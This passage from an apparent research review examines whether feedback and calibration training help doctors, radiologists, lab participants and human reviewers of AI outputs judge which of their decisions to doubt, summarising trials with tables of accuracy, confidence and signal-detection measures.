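Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, tried the same kind of feedback on harder cases, where earlier work had found worse calibration. They randomly assigned 69 trainee general practitioners to diagnose 12 cases with or without seeing the correct answer after each. Calibration error was 0.46 with feedback and 0.42 without, not a significant difference. The trainees' confidence ratings, on a scale from 1 to 9, suggest what happened:

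| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy score | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Confidence when right | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Confidence when wrong | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Difference in confidence | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Feedback lowered confidence mostly in correct diagnoses, where it should have stayed high. Kuhn and colleagues think that trainees who saw their mistakes became more cautious about everything. The smaller difference in the bottom row may mean that their confidence also became less informative. However, the researchers did not test that difference, and they compared right and wrong diagnoses only after seeing the main result.

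*Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (Staal, Katarya and colleagues, 2023) reported a more positive result. Interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, choosing from five options each time. One group got no feedback, another learned whether each answer was right, and a third saw the correct diagnosis with an explanation. The 116 who finished then diagnosed 10 new X-rays without feedback.

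| Feedback during training | Right on the new X-rays | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 57% | +8 points |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 64% | −1 point |
| Correct diagnosis and explanation | 68% | 64% | −4 points |

The interns clearly got better at reading X-rays. Their average confidence also ended up closer to their accuracy, but mainly because their accuracy rose. Staal and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether the interns became better judges of their own answers.

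The study measured calibration as the R² between each intern's average confidence and average accuracy, which rose from 0.05 without feedback to 0.19 with explanations. This measures whether better interns were more confident, so it can't show whether an intern was less confident when wrong. The rise is only about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. On difficult X-rays, R² was 0.02 or less in every group.

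All three trials tested people in the same session as the training, on cases with no consequences for patients. None showed participants how their confidence compared with their accuracy over a series of cases, the kind of feedback that improved calibration in some forecasting studies. The trials are therefore weak evidence against calibration training in medicine, but they do suggest that showing doctors the correct answers isn't enough to teach them which of their diagnoses to doubt.

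### Better probabilities, same prescriptions

Some older studies trained doctors to estimate probabilities. Doctors often judge whether a sore throat is strep, a bacterial infection, before getting a laboratory result. In *Teaching Old Dogs New Tricks* (1990), 11 experienced physicians attended a one-hour lecture, had three sessions of computer feedback and received monthly reports of how many throat cultures were positive. Their predictions for simulated patients improved. *Controlled Trial Using Computerized Feedback to Improve Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments* (Poses, 1992) studied similar training with 14 physicians. The computer program taught them a statistical rule for predicting strep, and Poses considered the approach promising.

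Poses, Cebul and Wigton (1995), in *You Can Lead a Horse to Water*, then studied how the training affected doctors treating real patients at a student health service in Pennsylvania. After the training, the doctors overestimated the probability of strep much less. But they prescribed antibiotics to 40% of patients (90 of 225), compared with 34.5% (100 of 290) before. Given the number of patients, the true change could be anything from a fall of 3 percentage points to a rise of 14. At a comparison site in Nebraska, where doctors had only a standard lecture, neither their estimates nor their prescribing changed much.

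If the doctors had been prescribing according to their estimates, lower estimates should have led to fewer prescriptions. Either the estimates had little influence on their decisions, or the doctors began treating patients at lower probabilities than before. A reviewer of AI output could likewise learn to estimate 10% instead of 40% and still reject the same outputs.

The lower estimates don't show better discrimination either. The doctors could have lowered all their estimates after learning from regular reports of how many cultures were positive that strep was rarer than they thought.

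### What accuracy alone leaves out

Someone reading a screening mammogram decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Recalling a woman with cancer is a hit, and recalling one without it is a false alarm. Medical papers often report "specificity", the share of women without cancer who are not recalled, instead of the false-alarm rate. Radiologists can measure both hits and false alarms because test sets include normal mammograms and screening registries can show which women later developed cancer.

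Much diagnostic education instead asks learners to name the condition a patient has. In Kuhn and colleagues' trial, for example, all 12 patients had a condition to name. Such a test gives the share of correct diagnoses but no false-alarm rate. If a course makes doctors readier to diagnose heart failure, they will do better on a test that includes patients with heart failure. But if few of the other patients have similar symptoms, the test won't show how often the doctors now diagnose heart failure wrongly.

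Staal and colleagues published only overall accuracy, so some of the improvement could have come from interns becoming more inclined to diagnose disease. They could have reported accuracy separately for normal and abnormal X-rays, because 2 of their 10 test X-rays showed no abnormality.

*Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* shows why it is useful to report both rates. Radiologists read the same kind of test material with no limit on recalls and then with a limit of 10%. The d' and c below come from the published medians.

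| | No limit | 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 55% |
| False-alarm rate | 19% | 5% |
| d' | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| c | 0.0 | +0.8 |

Only the radiologists' threshold changed much, although either rate alone would suggest a large change in skill. The area under the ROC curve fell from 0.84 to 0.75, but this may be because the radiologists stopped using different ratings for the women they did not recall. Straight lines through the single point in the right-hand column also give an area of 0.75.

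### Practice sets for mammogram readers

*Educational interventions to improve screening mammography interpretation* (Geller, Bogart and colleagues, 2014) reports one of the stronger trials of training on cases with known outcomes. The trial randomly assigned radiologists to a self-paced DVD, a one-day seminar with experts or a control group, and 102 radiologists finished. The DVD and the seminar used the same 40 cases, 18 of them cancers, each with an explanation of why the woman should or should not be recalled. The DVD also had 21 optional cases. Nearly everyone in the training groups took the final test, on 110 new mammograms, three to nine months later.

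The DVD group's odds of finding an abnormality that experts would recall improved by a factor of 1.34 relative to the control group's (95% interval 1.00 to 1.81). False alarms did not change significantly. The share of justified recalls also improved, whether researchers judged them by expert opinion or by whether the woman had cancer.

This combination suggests better discrimination. If radiologists had only become readier to recall patients, they would have caught more abnormalities, but a smaller share of their recalls would normally have been justified. However, the improvement in hits was barely significant and appeared only when expert opinion was the standard.

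The seminar did worse. Its participants raised more false alarms than the control group, with no detectable gain in hits. They may have shifted towards recalling more women, or they may have lost skill. It is unclear why the same cases had such different effects. Chance may explain some of the difference, since the researchers compared each format with the control group, not with the other format.

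Studies without a control group are harder to interpret. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, Trieu, Lewis and colleagues (2021) gave 25 Vietnamese radiologists a practice set dominated by stellate (star-shaped) or spiculated (spiky) masses, which Vietnamese readers often missed. After seeing the answers, the radiologists read a second set with more varied cancers. The hit rate was 11% higher than on the practice set, but specificity was 18.5% lower and the area under the ROC curve was 5% lower.

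Trieu and colleagues conclude that the training improved cancer detection. The radiologists seem more likely to have lowered their threshold for recall, since they recalled many more women and were worse at distinguishing those with cancer from those without it. But they also marked the correct location of cancers more often, and the greater difficulty of the second set could have hidden an improvement. A control group that read both sets without feedback would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

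*Improvement of Cancer Detection on Mammograms via BREAST Test Sets* (Trieu, Tapia and colleagues, 2019) has the same problem. Its 50 readers in Australia and New Zealand located 21–31% more cancers on later practice sets than on the first. They may have learned from the feedback, become used to the test or found the later cases easier.

### Effects on real screening

Good results on a practice set may not carry over to clinical work. Miglioretti and colleagues compared radiologists' test scores with their clinical performance. On sets with 15 cancers that were hard to find, the correlation was 0.46 for hit rates and 0.24 for specificity. On sets with 30 cancers, the correlations were close to zero. The correlations must be weak partly because each radiologist's clinical record included few cancers, which would hide even a strong relationship. But with correlations this weak, a higher test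 score is not enough to show that patients benefit.

Carney, Abraham and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of an educational intervention designed to reduce unnecessary recall*, directly measured the effect of a one-hour online course on real patients. The course was designed to change American radiologists' threshold so that they would recall fewer healthy women. It showed them their own recall and detection rates next to their peers' rates and national benchmarks, explained how rare breast cancer was among their patients, and discussed fear of lawsuits.

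The course did not reduce recalls. In the nine months after it, the odds of recall were 12% higher for the 22 radiologists who had taken it than for the control group, after adjusting for earlier differences (95% interval for the odds ratio 1.00 to 1.27). In the next nine months they were 10% higher, but this difference was not significant. The unadjusted rates moved slightly in the intended direction, but that change was not significant either. Even radiologists who had set themselves realistic goals did not change.

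Carney and colleagues suggest that the one-hour course was too short, since earlier courses with better results lasted 8 to 32 hours. The kind of feedback may also matter. In the blood-cell labelling experiment, feedback on individual images shifted people's threshold, but these radiologists saw only summaries of their performance. The trial was also small. Of 196 eligible radiologists, 74 agreed to take part and 41 finished the course.

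Research on Australian practice sets is more encouraging but less rigorous. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* (Qenam, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the records of 41 readers for the two years before and after the year they first took a practice set. The median number of cancers found per 10,000 women rose from 55.2 to 61.6 (p = 0.06). Detection rose for 28 readers and fell for 13. The table gives median results for each group, with d' and c calculated from the median test scores.

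| | Detection rose | Detection fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 10,000, before | 52.7 | 61.8 |
| Cancers found per 10,000, after | 62.4 | 54.8 |
| Hit rate on the practice set | 92.5% | 85% |
| False-alarm rate on the practice set | 33.5% | 17% |
| d' | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| c | −0.5 | 0.0 |

The two groups more or less swapped places, which chance alone would tend to cause. A typical reader found about 42 cancers in two years, and random variation in that number changes the detection rate by about 9 per 10,000. Readers who had a poor first period by chance would usually do better in the next one.

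The difference in criterion is harder to attribute to chance. The readers who improved were no better at telling cancers from normal mammograms on the practice set, but they were much more willing to recall. They may also have begun to recall more women at work. This analysis did not include recall rates, so it can't show whether they found more cancers by becoming more skilled or by lowering their threshold.

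Earlier audits by the same team, which Qenam and colleagues summarise, suggest that readers' skill improved. After taking practice sets, readers found more cancers while recalling fewer women, which a change in threshold alone can't produce. In a later comparison, readers who took the sets and read at least 2,000 cases a year also improved relative to colleagues who hadn't taken them. But readers weren't randomly assigned to take the sets, and those who did may have been more eager to improve.

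Geertse, Paap and colleagues (2019) reviewed studies of extra training for mammogram readers in *Utility of Supplemental Training to Improve Radiologist Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*. Hit rates on test sets improved in every study that measured them, and specificity improved in 75%, according to Health Imaging's *Supplemental training packs potential to improve performance in reading screening mammograms*. Recall rates in actual screening improved in 83% of the studies that reported them. These counts don't show how large the improvements were or whether the training caused them, and Geertse and colleagues call for better study designs that isolate the effect of training.

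### Reflection, cautionary cases and prompts

Other training tries to change how doctors think about a case. In deliberate reflection, a doctor makes an initial diagnosis and then reconsiders it. A checklist can prompt a similar second look with a fixed list of questions. Moura, Costa Filho and colleagues note in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* that reflection had improved accuracy in internal medicine and general practice, but that nobody had studied its effect on calibration. They set out to test that effect in dermatology, where diagnosis depends mostly on what the doctor sees.

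Doctors can become more accurate after reflection without knowing when to reflect. If a researcher tells them to reconsider every case, they don't need to recognise which diagnoses are doubtful. At work, where there is less time, they would have to choose which cases to reconsider.

*Using clinical cases with diagnostic errors and malpractice claims* tested whether stories of other doctors' mistakes, used in general-practice education, make people more alert to their own. It found no significant effect on later performance.

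| Cases used in teaching | Participants | Score for the most probable diagnosis | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39 | 0.39 | 55% |
| With a diagnostic error | 19 | 0.47 | 55% |
| With a malpractice claim | 30 | 0.41 | 55% |

The groups were too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. But average confidence was almost identical across the groups, so the cautionary cases apparently did not make people more cautious.

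Teaching can also raise confidence without improving skill. *POCUS*, a study of gallbladder ultrasound training, found that both conventional teaching and a computer-based course made participants more confident, but only the computer-based group became more accurate. An organisation that asked trainees how much they had learned could therefore have judged the two courses equally successful.

In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, 10 physicians judged whether to trust an AI's suggestions in each of 20 cases, while another 10 used the AI without this step. The first group was right in 41.5% of cases and the second in 46%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a benefit of about 4 percentage points to a loss of about 13, so a large benefit from the added judgement is unlikely.

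When physicians had judged the AI's suggestions correctly, 54.5% of their diagnoses were right, compared with 20.8% when they had misjudged them. This doesn't show that judging the AI better improves diagnosis, because a physician who already knows the answer can easily tell whether the AI's suggestions are right.

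## Laboratory attempts to train metacognitive sensitivity

The trials in forecasting and medicine mostly measured whether people's average confidence matched their accuracy. Psychologists have tested more directly whether people can learn to tell their right decisions from their wrong ones. They use simple tasks because estimating meta-d' and M-ratio requires hundreds of decisions per person.

### Points for accurate confidence

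*Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues, 2019) reported a promising result from training 61 people online over eight sessions of 270 decisions each. Participants saw two images, chose the one with brighter lines and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The program adjusted the brightness throughout so that everyone was right about 75% of the time, which kept changes in skill at the task from distorting the results.

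Participants received points after every 27 decisions. The 32 people in the control group earned points for coping with harder images, and the 29 in the experimental group earned them for confidence that matched their accuracy. Everyone took a test without feedback before and after the training. The test included an untrained memory task, in which participants chose which of two images they had seen earlier.

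The experimental group's score for each decision was

$$1 - (a - p)^2$$

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the probability that the researchers assigned to the confidence rating. This is one minus the Brier score, so higher is better.

The experimental group's average score rose between the two tests, while the control group's fell. The improvement was about the same in the memory and brightness tasks. M-ratio also rose in the experimental group (p = 0.015), and this change differed significantly from the control group's (p = 0.011).

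However, the evidence that the benefit carried over to memory comes only from the score. The data for M-ratio alone were inconclusive, possibly because M-ratios in the memory task were already high before training. Some carry-over is plausible, since *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* found that people's M-ratios on different tasks partly depend on a shared ability.

The score can also rise without any gain in metacognitive sensitivity. Someone who gives every decision the same rating has no such sensitivity, but their score depends heavily on which rating they choose. The middle columns show this for a person who is right 75% of the time. The last two columns show a different scoring rule, which a later study used.

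| Rating given every time | Assigned probability, original rule | Average score | Assigned probability, later rule | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.64 | 67% | 0.81 |
| 3 | 67% | 0.81 | 83% | 0.81 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.75 | 100% | 0.75 |

Under the original rule, a person could gain 0.17 just by answering 3 instead of 2. The same change would raise the score on any task where people are right more than half the time, including the memory task. The experimental group's confidence did rise sharply in the first training session.

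### Rewards and a change of scale

*Metacognitive Improvement* (Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues, 2022) argued that the rise in M-ratio might not be real learning either, citing two problems with the experiment.

One was that the test before training offered no points. Earlier research had found that the prospect of a reward makes people more confident even when they perform no better. Participants may also have rated their confidence more carefully once doing so earned them points, and continued to do so in the final test.

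The other problem was that the confidence scale changed its meaning. In the first test, a 1 meant "very low confidence". A pure guess between two images is right half the time, so a 1 would naturally mean a 50% chance of being right. During training, the experimental group learned that a 1 meant certainty of being wrong. Even when guessing, people now earned only 0.50 on average for a 1 but 0.72 for a 2, so they had good reason to avoid the lowest rating.

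In theory, a general rise in confidence does not affect M-ratio, but people do not keep the cutoffs between their ratings perfectly steady, and that unsteadiness lowers M-ratio. Someone who starts using mostly two ratings instead of four has fewer cutoffs to keep steady, so their M-ratio can rise even though they have learned nothing about which decisions to doubt.

Carpenter and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They simulated a general rise in confidence by shifting people's original ratings upwards, which improved the score but lowered M-ratio. However, in Rahnev's later tests, a bias towards high confidence raised M-ratio slightly. The effect seems to depend on how the ratings shift, so the simulation does not rule out the objection.

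Rouy and colleagues reanalysed the original data and found that M-ratio had already risen between the first test and the first training session. From that session to the final test, the change in M-ratio did not differ significantly between the two groups. Confidence in the experimental group jumped between the last five decisions of the first test and the first five of training, before participants had received any points.

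This makes gradual learning over eight sessions less likely, but people might have learned something useful within the first session. An analysis of all eight training sessions found weak evidence for a training effect, with a Bayes factor of 2.5. This means the data were 2.5 times as likely if the groups had changed differently as they were if the groups had not.

Rouy and colleagues then repeated the training with both problems corrected. Participants earned points in all ten sessions, and the scoring rule treated a confidence rating of 1 as a 50% chance of being right. This time M-ratio did not improve relative to the original control group. The Bayes factor was 0.17, so the data were about six times as likely if training had no effect as if it had one.

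The new group had only 18 people, because the researchers had planned to stop as soon as the Bayes factor fell below 0.2 or rose above 5, and it crossed one of those thresholds at the first check. They did not recruit a new control group. Early in the first session, participants received instructions and practiced with feedback on their confidence, so any quick learning could have happened before the first measurement. M-ratios in that session were somewhat higher than in the original experiment, which may have left little room for improvement.

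The replication therefore doesn't show that such training is impossible, but rewards and a new use of the scale could explain the original experiment's results, so it can't show that the training works. Rewards seem the more likely cause of the rise in confidence. Average confidence was just as high in the replication, where the scoring rule gave a 3 no advantage over a 2.

### Feedback after every answer

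Haddara and Rahnev (2022), in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, tested a simpler kind of feedback on many more people. In their first experiment, 443 participants judged whether a grid contained more Xs or Os and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. About half learned after each of 330 trials whether they had been right. Everyone then did a similar task with red and blue circles, without feedback.

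| X and O task | Feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|
| d' | 1.79 | 1.80 |
| meta-d' | 1.23 | 1.33 |
| M-ratio | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Spread of c between people (standard deviation) | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Correlation between d' and average confidence | 0.27 | 0.01 |

Feedback did not improve either kind of sensitivity, but it did seem to reduce bias. Values of c were closer together, which suggests that fewer people strongly favoured one letter, although a second test of this fell just short of significance (p = 0.065). With feedback, people who were better at the task also tended to be more confident, which was not true without it.

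Haddara and Rahnev call this better confidence calibration. But the correlation is across people, so it can't show whether anyone's stated confidence matched their accuracy. Neither benefit carried over to the task with red and blue circles, even though the two tasks were almost identical in form.

A second experiment gave 75 people 500 trials a day for seven days, and 60 remained after exclusions. Both d' and meta-d' rose slightly with practice, but no faster in the group that received feedback. The data were more than eight times as likely if feedback did not raise meta-d' as if it did.

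These are the strongest results against the idea that people learn which decisions to doubt just by finding out when they were wrong. They don't directly contradict Carpenter and colleagues, who scored participants' confidence ratings. They also come from tasks that showed each image for half a second and offered little to learn about what makes a case difficult. A reviewer who finds out why an output was wrong might learn something more useful.

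### Broader and more recent evidence

A meta-analysis by Zhai, Yang and colleagues, *Impact of Cognitive Training on Metacognitive Abilities*, found more favourable results. It combined 46 articles with 5,618 participants. The average benefit was 0.62 standard deviations for metacognitive efficiency (the quantity that M-ratio measures), 0.49 for metacognitive bias and 0.33 for metacognitive sensitivity.

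These averages are hard to apply to reviewers. The analysis covers interventions as different as meditation and classroom teaching, and it accepted trials without random assignment. It also includes the experiment by Carpenter and colleagues, and averaging does not remove the problems that Rouy and colleagues identified in it.

*Think twice* tested a change of procedure instead of training in two online experiments. Participants rated their confidence and then immediately rated it again, and the second rating separated right answers from wrong ones better than the first. Reviewers could do this without training, although it would take extra time.

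In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, Ngai and Gilbert (2026) tested whether better calibration can lead to better decisions. Participants had to remember where to drag certain numbered circles. They could rely on memory and earn 10 points for each correct circle, or set reminders and earn fewer. Someone who remembers 60% of the circles unaided, and all of them with reminders, should choose reminders whenever they are worth more than 6 points per circle.

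In an experiment with 164 people, some predicted their performance on five practice trials and then saw how well they had done. Their later predictions were more accurate, and they made better choices about reminders. A second experiment with 416 people confirmed this, and making predictions without feedback did not help. In an earlier study that did not pay people for good choices, similar training improved their predictions but not their choices.

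This is encouraging, because better probability estimates did not reduce antibiotic prescriptions in the sore throat study. But to choose well in the reminder task, people need to know only how good their memory is on average, while a reviewer who has to pick out doubtful decisions needs to know which ones are likely to be wrong.

### Learning from a cautious AI

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, November 2026) describes an experiment that tried to teach calibration by showing people an AI's probabilities. In it, 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells were blasts, the cancerous cells used in the earlier labelling experiments. Participants knew that half of the cells were blasts.

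After studying 40 examples, participants judged 100 cells and saw the correct answer after each judgement. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each, having learned that the AI was about 94% accurate. Finally, they judged cells without help, and a better Brier score gave them a better chance of winning $4. The main comparison is between the first 100 judgements and 120 judgements of new cells in the final test.

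The researchers randomly assigned 100 people to each of three displays, all based on the same AI:

- The original display showed the AI's own probabilities. These were too cautious for such an accurate system, because the AI had learned from probabilities based on human judgements.
- The recalibrated display showed more extreme probabilities that matched the AI's accuracy. On more than 80% of the images, they were at most 10% or at least 90%.
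- The categorical display showed only "blast" or "non-blast".

| | Original | Recalibrated | Categorical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error before | 0.063 | 0.062 | 0.067 |
| Calibration error after | 0.041 | 0.068 | 0.067 |
| Resolution before | 0.058 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| Resolution after | 0.068 | 0.061 | 0.052 |
| Accuracy before | 70% | 69% | 67% |
| Accuracy after | 74% | 72% | 70% |

Only the original display improved calibration. With it, people's calibration error fell by 0.021 more than with the categorical display (95% interval 0.008 to 0.034) and by 0.026 more than with the recalibrated one (0.013 to 0.039). The AI's calibration error was 0.036 in the original display and 0.005 in the recalibrated one, so people learned more from the less well-calibrated display.

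The figures in the table imply that all three groups began with Brier scores of about 0.25 to 0.27, no better than answering 50% every time. The group with the original display ended at about 0.22, while the other two hardly changed.

Participants' initial judgements were much too extreme. Hegeman and colleagues measured this by fitting the log-odds formula that Epping and colleagues had used to adjust probabilities. An α of 1 means that judgements are appropriately extreme, and a lower α means that they are too extreme. With the original display, α rose from 0.29 before participants saw the AI to 0.55 afterwards. On average, when these participants gave a 90% probability that a cell was a blast, it was one about 68% of the time before they saw the AI and about 76% afterwards.

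This could matter most where misses do the most harm. When an average participant gave a cell a 3% chance of being a blast before seeing the AI, the actual chance was about 29%. Someone who rejected only cells with a stated probability above 5% would have accepted such a cell. After the original display, the actual chance for a stated 3% was about 13%, which is better but still far too high to ignore.

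### More informative or only less extreme?

People can make their judgements less extreme by moving them all towards 50% or by learning which cells deserve more doubt. Only the second requires better discrimination. The example below shows the difference for a person whose accuracy stays at 70%.

| | Stated probability for the likelier answer | How often it is right | Calibration error | Resolution |
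|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% for every cell | 70% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Moves everything towards 50% | 70% for every cell | 70% | 0 | 0.04 |
| Learns which cells are hard | 85% for half, 55% for the rest | 85% and 55% | 0 | 0.0625 |

Hegeman and colleagues used a test of the whole distribution of judgements. Before applying it, they used the log-odds formula to replace each person's stated probabilities with the frequencies those probabilities stood for. In the example, the "before" judgements would become 70% for the likelier answer, the same as if the person had moved every judgement towards 50%. But a person who had learned which cells were hard would still have a mixture of 85% and 55%.

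The researchers then checked whether the adjusted judgements were more spread out, with the same average, after people had seen the AI. The statistician David Blackwell showed in 1951 that calibrated probabilities that are more spread out in this way are at least as useful for every decision, however serious each possible mistake is.

The adjusted judgements were only slightly more spread out in the final test, and the change looked about the same in all three groups. If people had learned from the AI's probabilities which cells were hard, the groups that saw probabilities should have improved more than the group that saw only "blast" or "non-blast". Hegeman and colleagues conclude that people became more cautious overall but did not learn which cells called for caution.

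The evidence for better discrimination is weaker than the evidence for better calibration. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and they judged the result from graphs without a statistical test. The increase in resolution was also 0.008 larger with the original display than with the recalibrated one (interval −0.001 to 0.017). A modest gain in discrimination is possible, but the experiment doesn't establish one.

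The original display probably helped because the participants were overconfident. The intelligence analysts Kelly and Mandel studied were underconfident on true-or-false questions, and a cautious AI might have made this worse for people like them. The experiment also used a single session and one kind of image, so it can't show whether the benefit lasts or extends to another task.

A display that is good for teaching may not be the best one for work. Hegeman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people helped by an AI made more accurate decisions when its probabilities were more extreme. They recommend openly labelling any display adjusted for teaching and keeping the AI's calibrated probabilities available.

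## Whether training carries over to reviewing AI outputs

Training could teach reviewers of AI output when to doubt themselves, when a particular AI tends to be wrong, or how to check the content itself, such as a drug dose, a citation or a line of code. A course can improve one of these skills without improving the others.

Psychologists call it near transfer when a skill carries over to a task much like the one practised, and far transfer when the new task is very different. Programmers show near transfer if practising on one model's code helps them catch more errors in that model's new code. An example of far transfer would be forecasters who learn calibration on elections and then catch more errors in AI-written contracts. Nobody seems to have tested far transfer from forecasting or medicine to AI review, and even near transfer can fail. In Haddara and Rahnev's experiment, the benefits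 of feedback on Xs and Os did not extend to an almost identical task with coloured circles.

### Knowing one's own limits

People who know how good they are at a task seem to gain more from an AI's help with it. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, asked 732 people how likely it was that the person in a photograph was over 21. Two thirds of them also saw an AI's estimate for half of the 160 photographs, which raised their accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Among people of equal ability, those one standard deviation better calibrated, meaning that their average confidence was closer to their accuracy, gained another 1.4 points.

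Nobody trained these participants, so the result doesn't show that training would have the same effect. People who were already well calibrated may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they worked. Caplin and colleagues leave open whether people can learn calibration for work with AI.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, had tried such training a few months earlier. In their main experiment, 117 people read short profiles and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. About half of them first made 20 practice predictions. After each one, they learned whether they had been right and whether they had been over- or underconfident, and they saw a summary at the end. Everyone then judged 20 more profiles. For each one, they made a prediction, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. The AI was right 75% of the time.

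The trained group's confidence matched its accuracy better than the untrained group's did. Trained participants also rejected the AI's right answers less often (fewer false alarms), but they accepted its wrong answers about as often as untrained participants did (no detectable change in hits). The AI gave only about five wrong answers, though, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest change in hits.

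Practice at predicting incomes may explain the improvement. The trained group had seen 20 more correct answers than the untrained group, and their predictions were more accurate even before they saw the AI's advice. When Ma and colleagues looked only at cases where a person's initial prediction differed from the AI's, the two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly.

Trained participants were also more likely to choose the more confident answer, whether it was their own or the AI's. This reduced their mistakes when the AI's confidence reliably indicated whether it was right, and increased them when it didn't. In the researchers' first study, the AI was wrong with high confidence in only one of the 20 cases. If the main experiment used the same mix, it provides little evidence about confident errors, which are probably the hardest for reviewers to catch.

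Lower self-confidence could make a reviewer worse at stopping errors. In the photograph experiment, less confident people did relatively badly when the AI was wrong, and more confident people did relatively badly when it was right. Calibration courses mostly lower people's confidence. A reviewer who leaves one doubting their own judgment may defer to the AI more, which would raise the criterion and let more errors through. Much depends on what reviewers do when in doubt, since they will catch more errors if they look something up or ask a colleague than if they give the AI the benefit of the doubt.

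Accurate self-knowledge may not be enough either. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, see an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, and then revise their own answer. Each person worked with seven advisers that differed in accuracy and confidence. The researchers compared each revision with the best one possible given what the person had seen.

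People whose own confidence was more informative used advice better, even after the researchers controlled for their accuracy. That supports the idea of a general skill that helps with AI advice. But in a second experiment, the researchers told a new group of participants how accurate and confident they and each adviser were, and how informative that confidence was. Overconfidence was 16 percentage points, down from 23 in the first experiment, but people used the advice no better overall. The advisers were on average as accurate as the participants, so their answers should have received about half the weight, but participants gave them only 35%.

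This result gives reason not to assume that better calibration will lead to better decisions about AI output, although it comes from comparing two separate experiments, and telling people these facts differs from training them. The doctors who learned to estimate the probability of strep throat more accurately did not prescribe fewer antibiotics either.

### Confidence that drifts towards the AI's

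Working with an AI may undo any improvement in calibration from a course. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people make 40 income predictions alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone. The AI's accuracy and average confidence were both 80%, while participants were right only 64% of the time without help.

People's average confidence moved towards the AI's while they worked with it and stayed closer to the AI's afterwards, but their accuracy did not change. During the middle stage, 201 of the 270 people were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards the AI's confidence made their calibration worse. The change in confidence was similar whether the AI gave advice, shared the decision or decided by itself while people watched.

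Half of the participants learned after every prediction whether they had been right, and their confidence drifted less toward the AI's. Once they worked without the AI, their confidence was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than it had been at the start. Participants without feedback kept most of the drift. Reviewers who seldom find out whether they were right are more like the group without feedback, so a calibration course may wear off faster for them than for forecasters, who eventually see how events turn out.

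Every participant worked with the AI in the middle stage, so some of the change may reflect growing familiarity with the task. The experiment also measured only average confidence, so it can't show whether people's metacognitive sensitivity changed.

Drift could also be useful. Li and colleagues suggest pairing overconfident people with a less confident AI. The blood-cell experiment in which novices learned from an AI's overly cautious probabilities fits that suggestion.

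### Learning when an AI is wrong

With feedback, people can quickly learn to interpret an AI's confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people one-second animations of coloured dots, each followed by an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. In each of 50 trials, participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether they had judged correctly.

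The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four AIs. With the standard AI, the best strategy was to accept answers given with more than 50% confidence. The best cutoff was 75% for the overconfident AI and 25% for the underconfident one. The fourth AI's confidence was reversed, so it was usually right when its confidence was low and wrong when its confidence was high.

The table below counts rejecting a wrong answer as a hit, whereas Li and Steyvers count recognising a right answer as one. This difference doesn't change d'. The d' values come from the groups' average rates.

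| | Standard, first 10 trials | Standard, last 10 trials | Reversed, first 10 trials | Reversed, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 86% | 42% | 69% |
| Hit rate | 52% | 82% | 32% | 65% |
| False-alarm rate | 28% | 10% | 49% | 27% |
| d' | 0.6 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 1.0 |

Accuracy rose from 55% to 87% with the overconfident AI and from 62% to 88% with the underconfident one. d' rose significantly with all four AIs, so the gains came from more than a change in how readily people accepted or rejected. But not everyone improved. The researchers counted people as failing to learn if they were right in no more than 60% of the last 20 trials, and 44% of those with the reversed AI failed, compared with fewer than 15% with each of the others. The true share of non-learners may be a little higher, because someone who guesses has about a 13% chance of scoring above 60% on 20 trials.

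This is strong evidence that people can learn how one AI's confidence relates to its accuracy. It is much weaker evidence about reviewing, because participants had no content to check. The two colours always had the same number of dots, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful information.

The lessons participants learned also apply only to the AI they practised with. Suppose someone learns to reject the overconfident AI's answers below 75% confidence, and the company then replaces it with the underconfident one. Under the experiment's settings, that person would at first reject about 99% of the new AI's right answers and nearly all of its wrong ones. Feedback would soon correct this, but a reviewer without feedback might keep rejecting right answers for a long time.

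The AI was also wrong half the time, so participants had about 25 wrong answers to learn from in 50 trials. At a 5% error rate, they would have had only two or three. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that they did not test transfer and that learning would probably be harder with delayed or no feedback.

People find such patterns harder to notice when they have more to attend to. In the first moving-dots experiment, participants spent 54 trials with each adviser and learned the right answer every time. They could tell which advisers were more accurate, but afterwards they rated the adviser whose confidence was highly informative no differently from the one whose confidence was useless. They also gave more weight to advisers with higher average confidence, even when those advisers were no more accurate.

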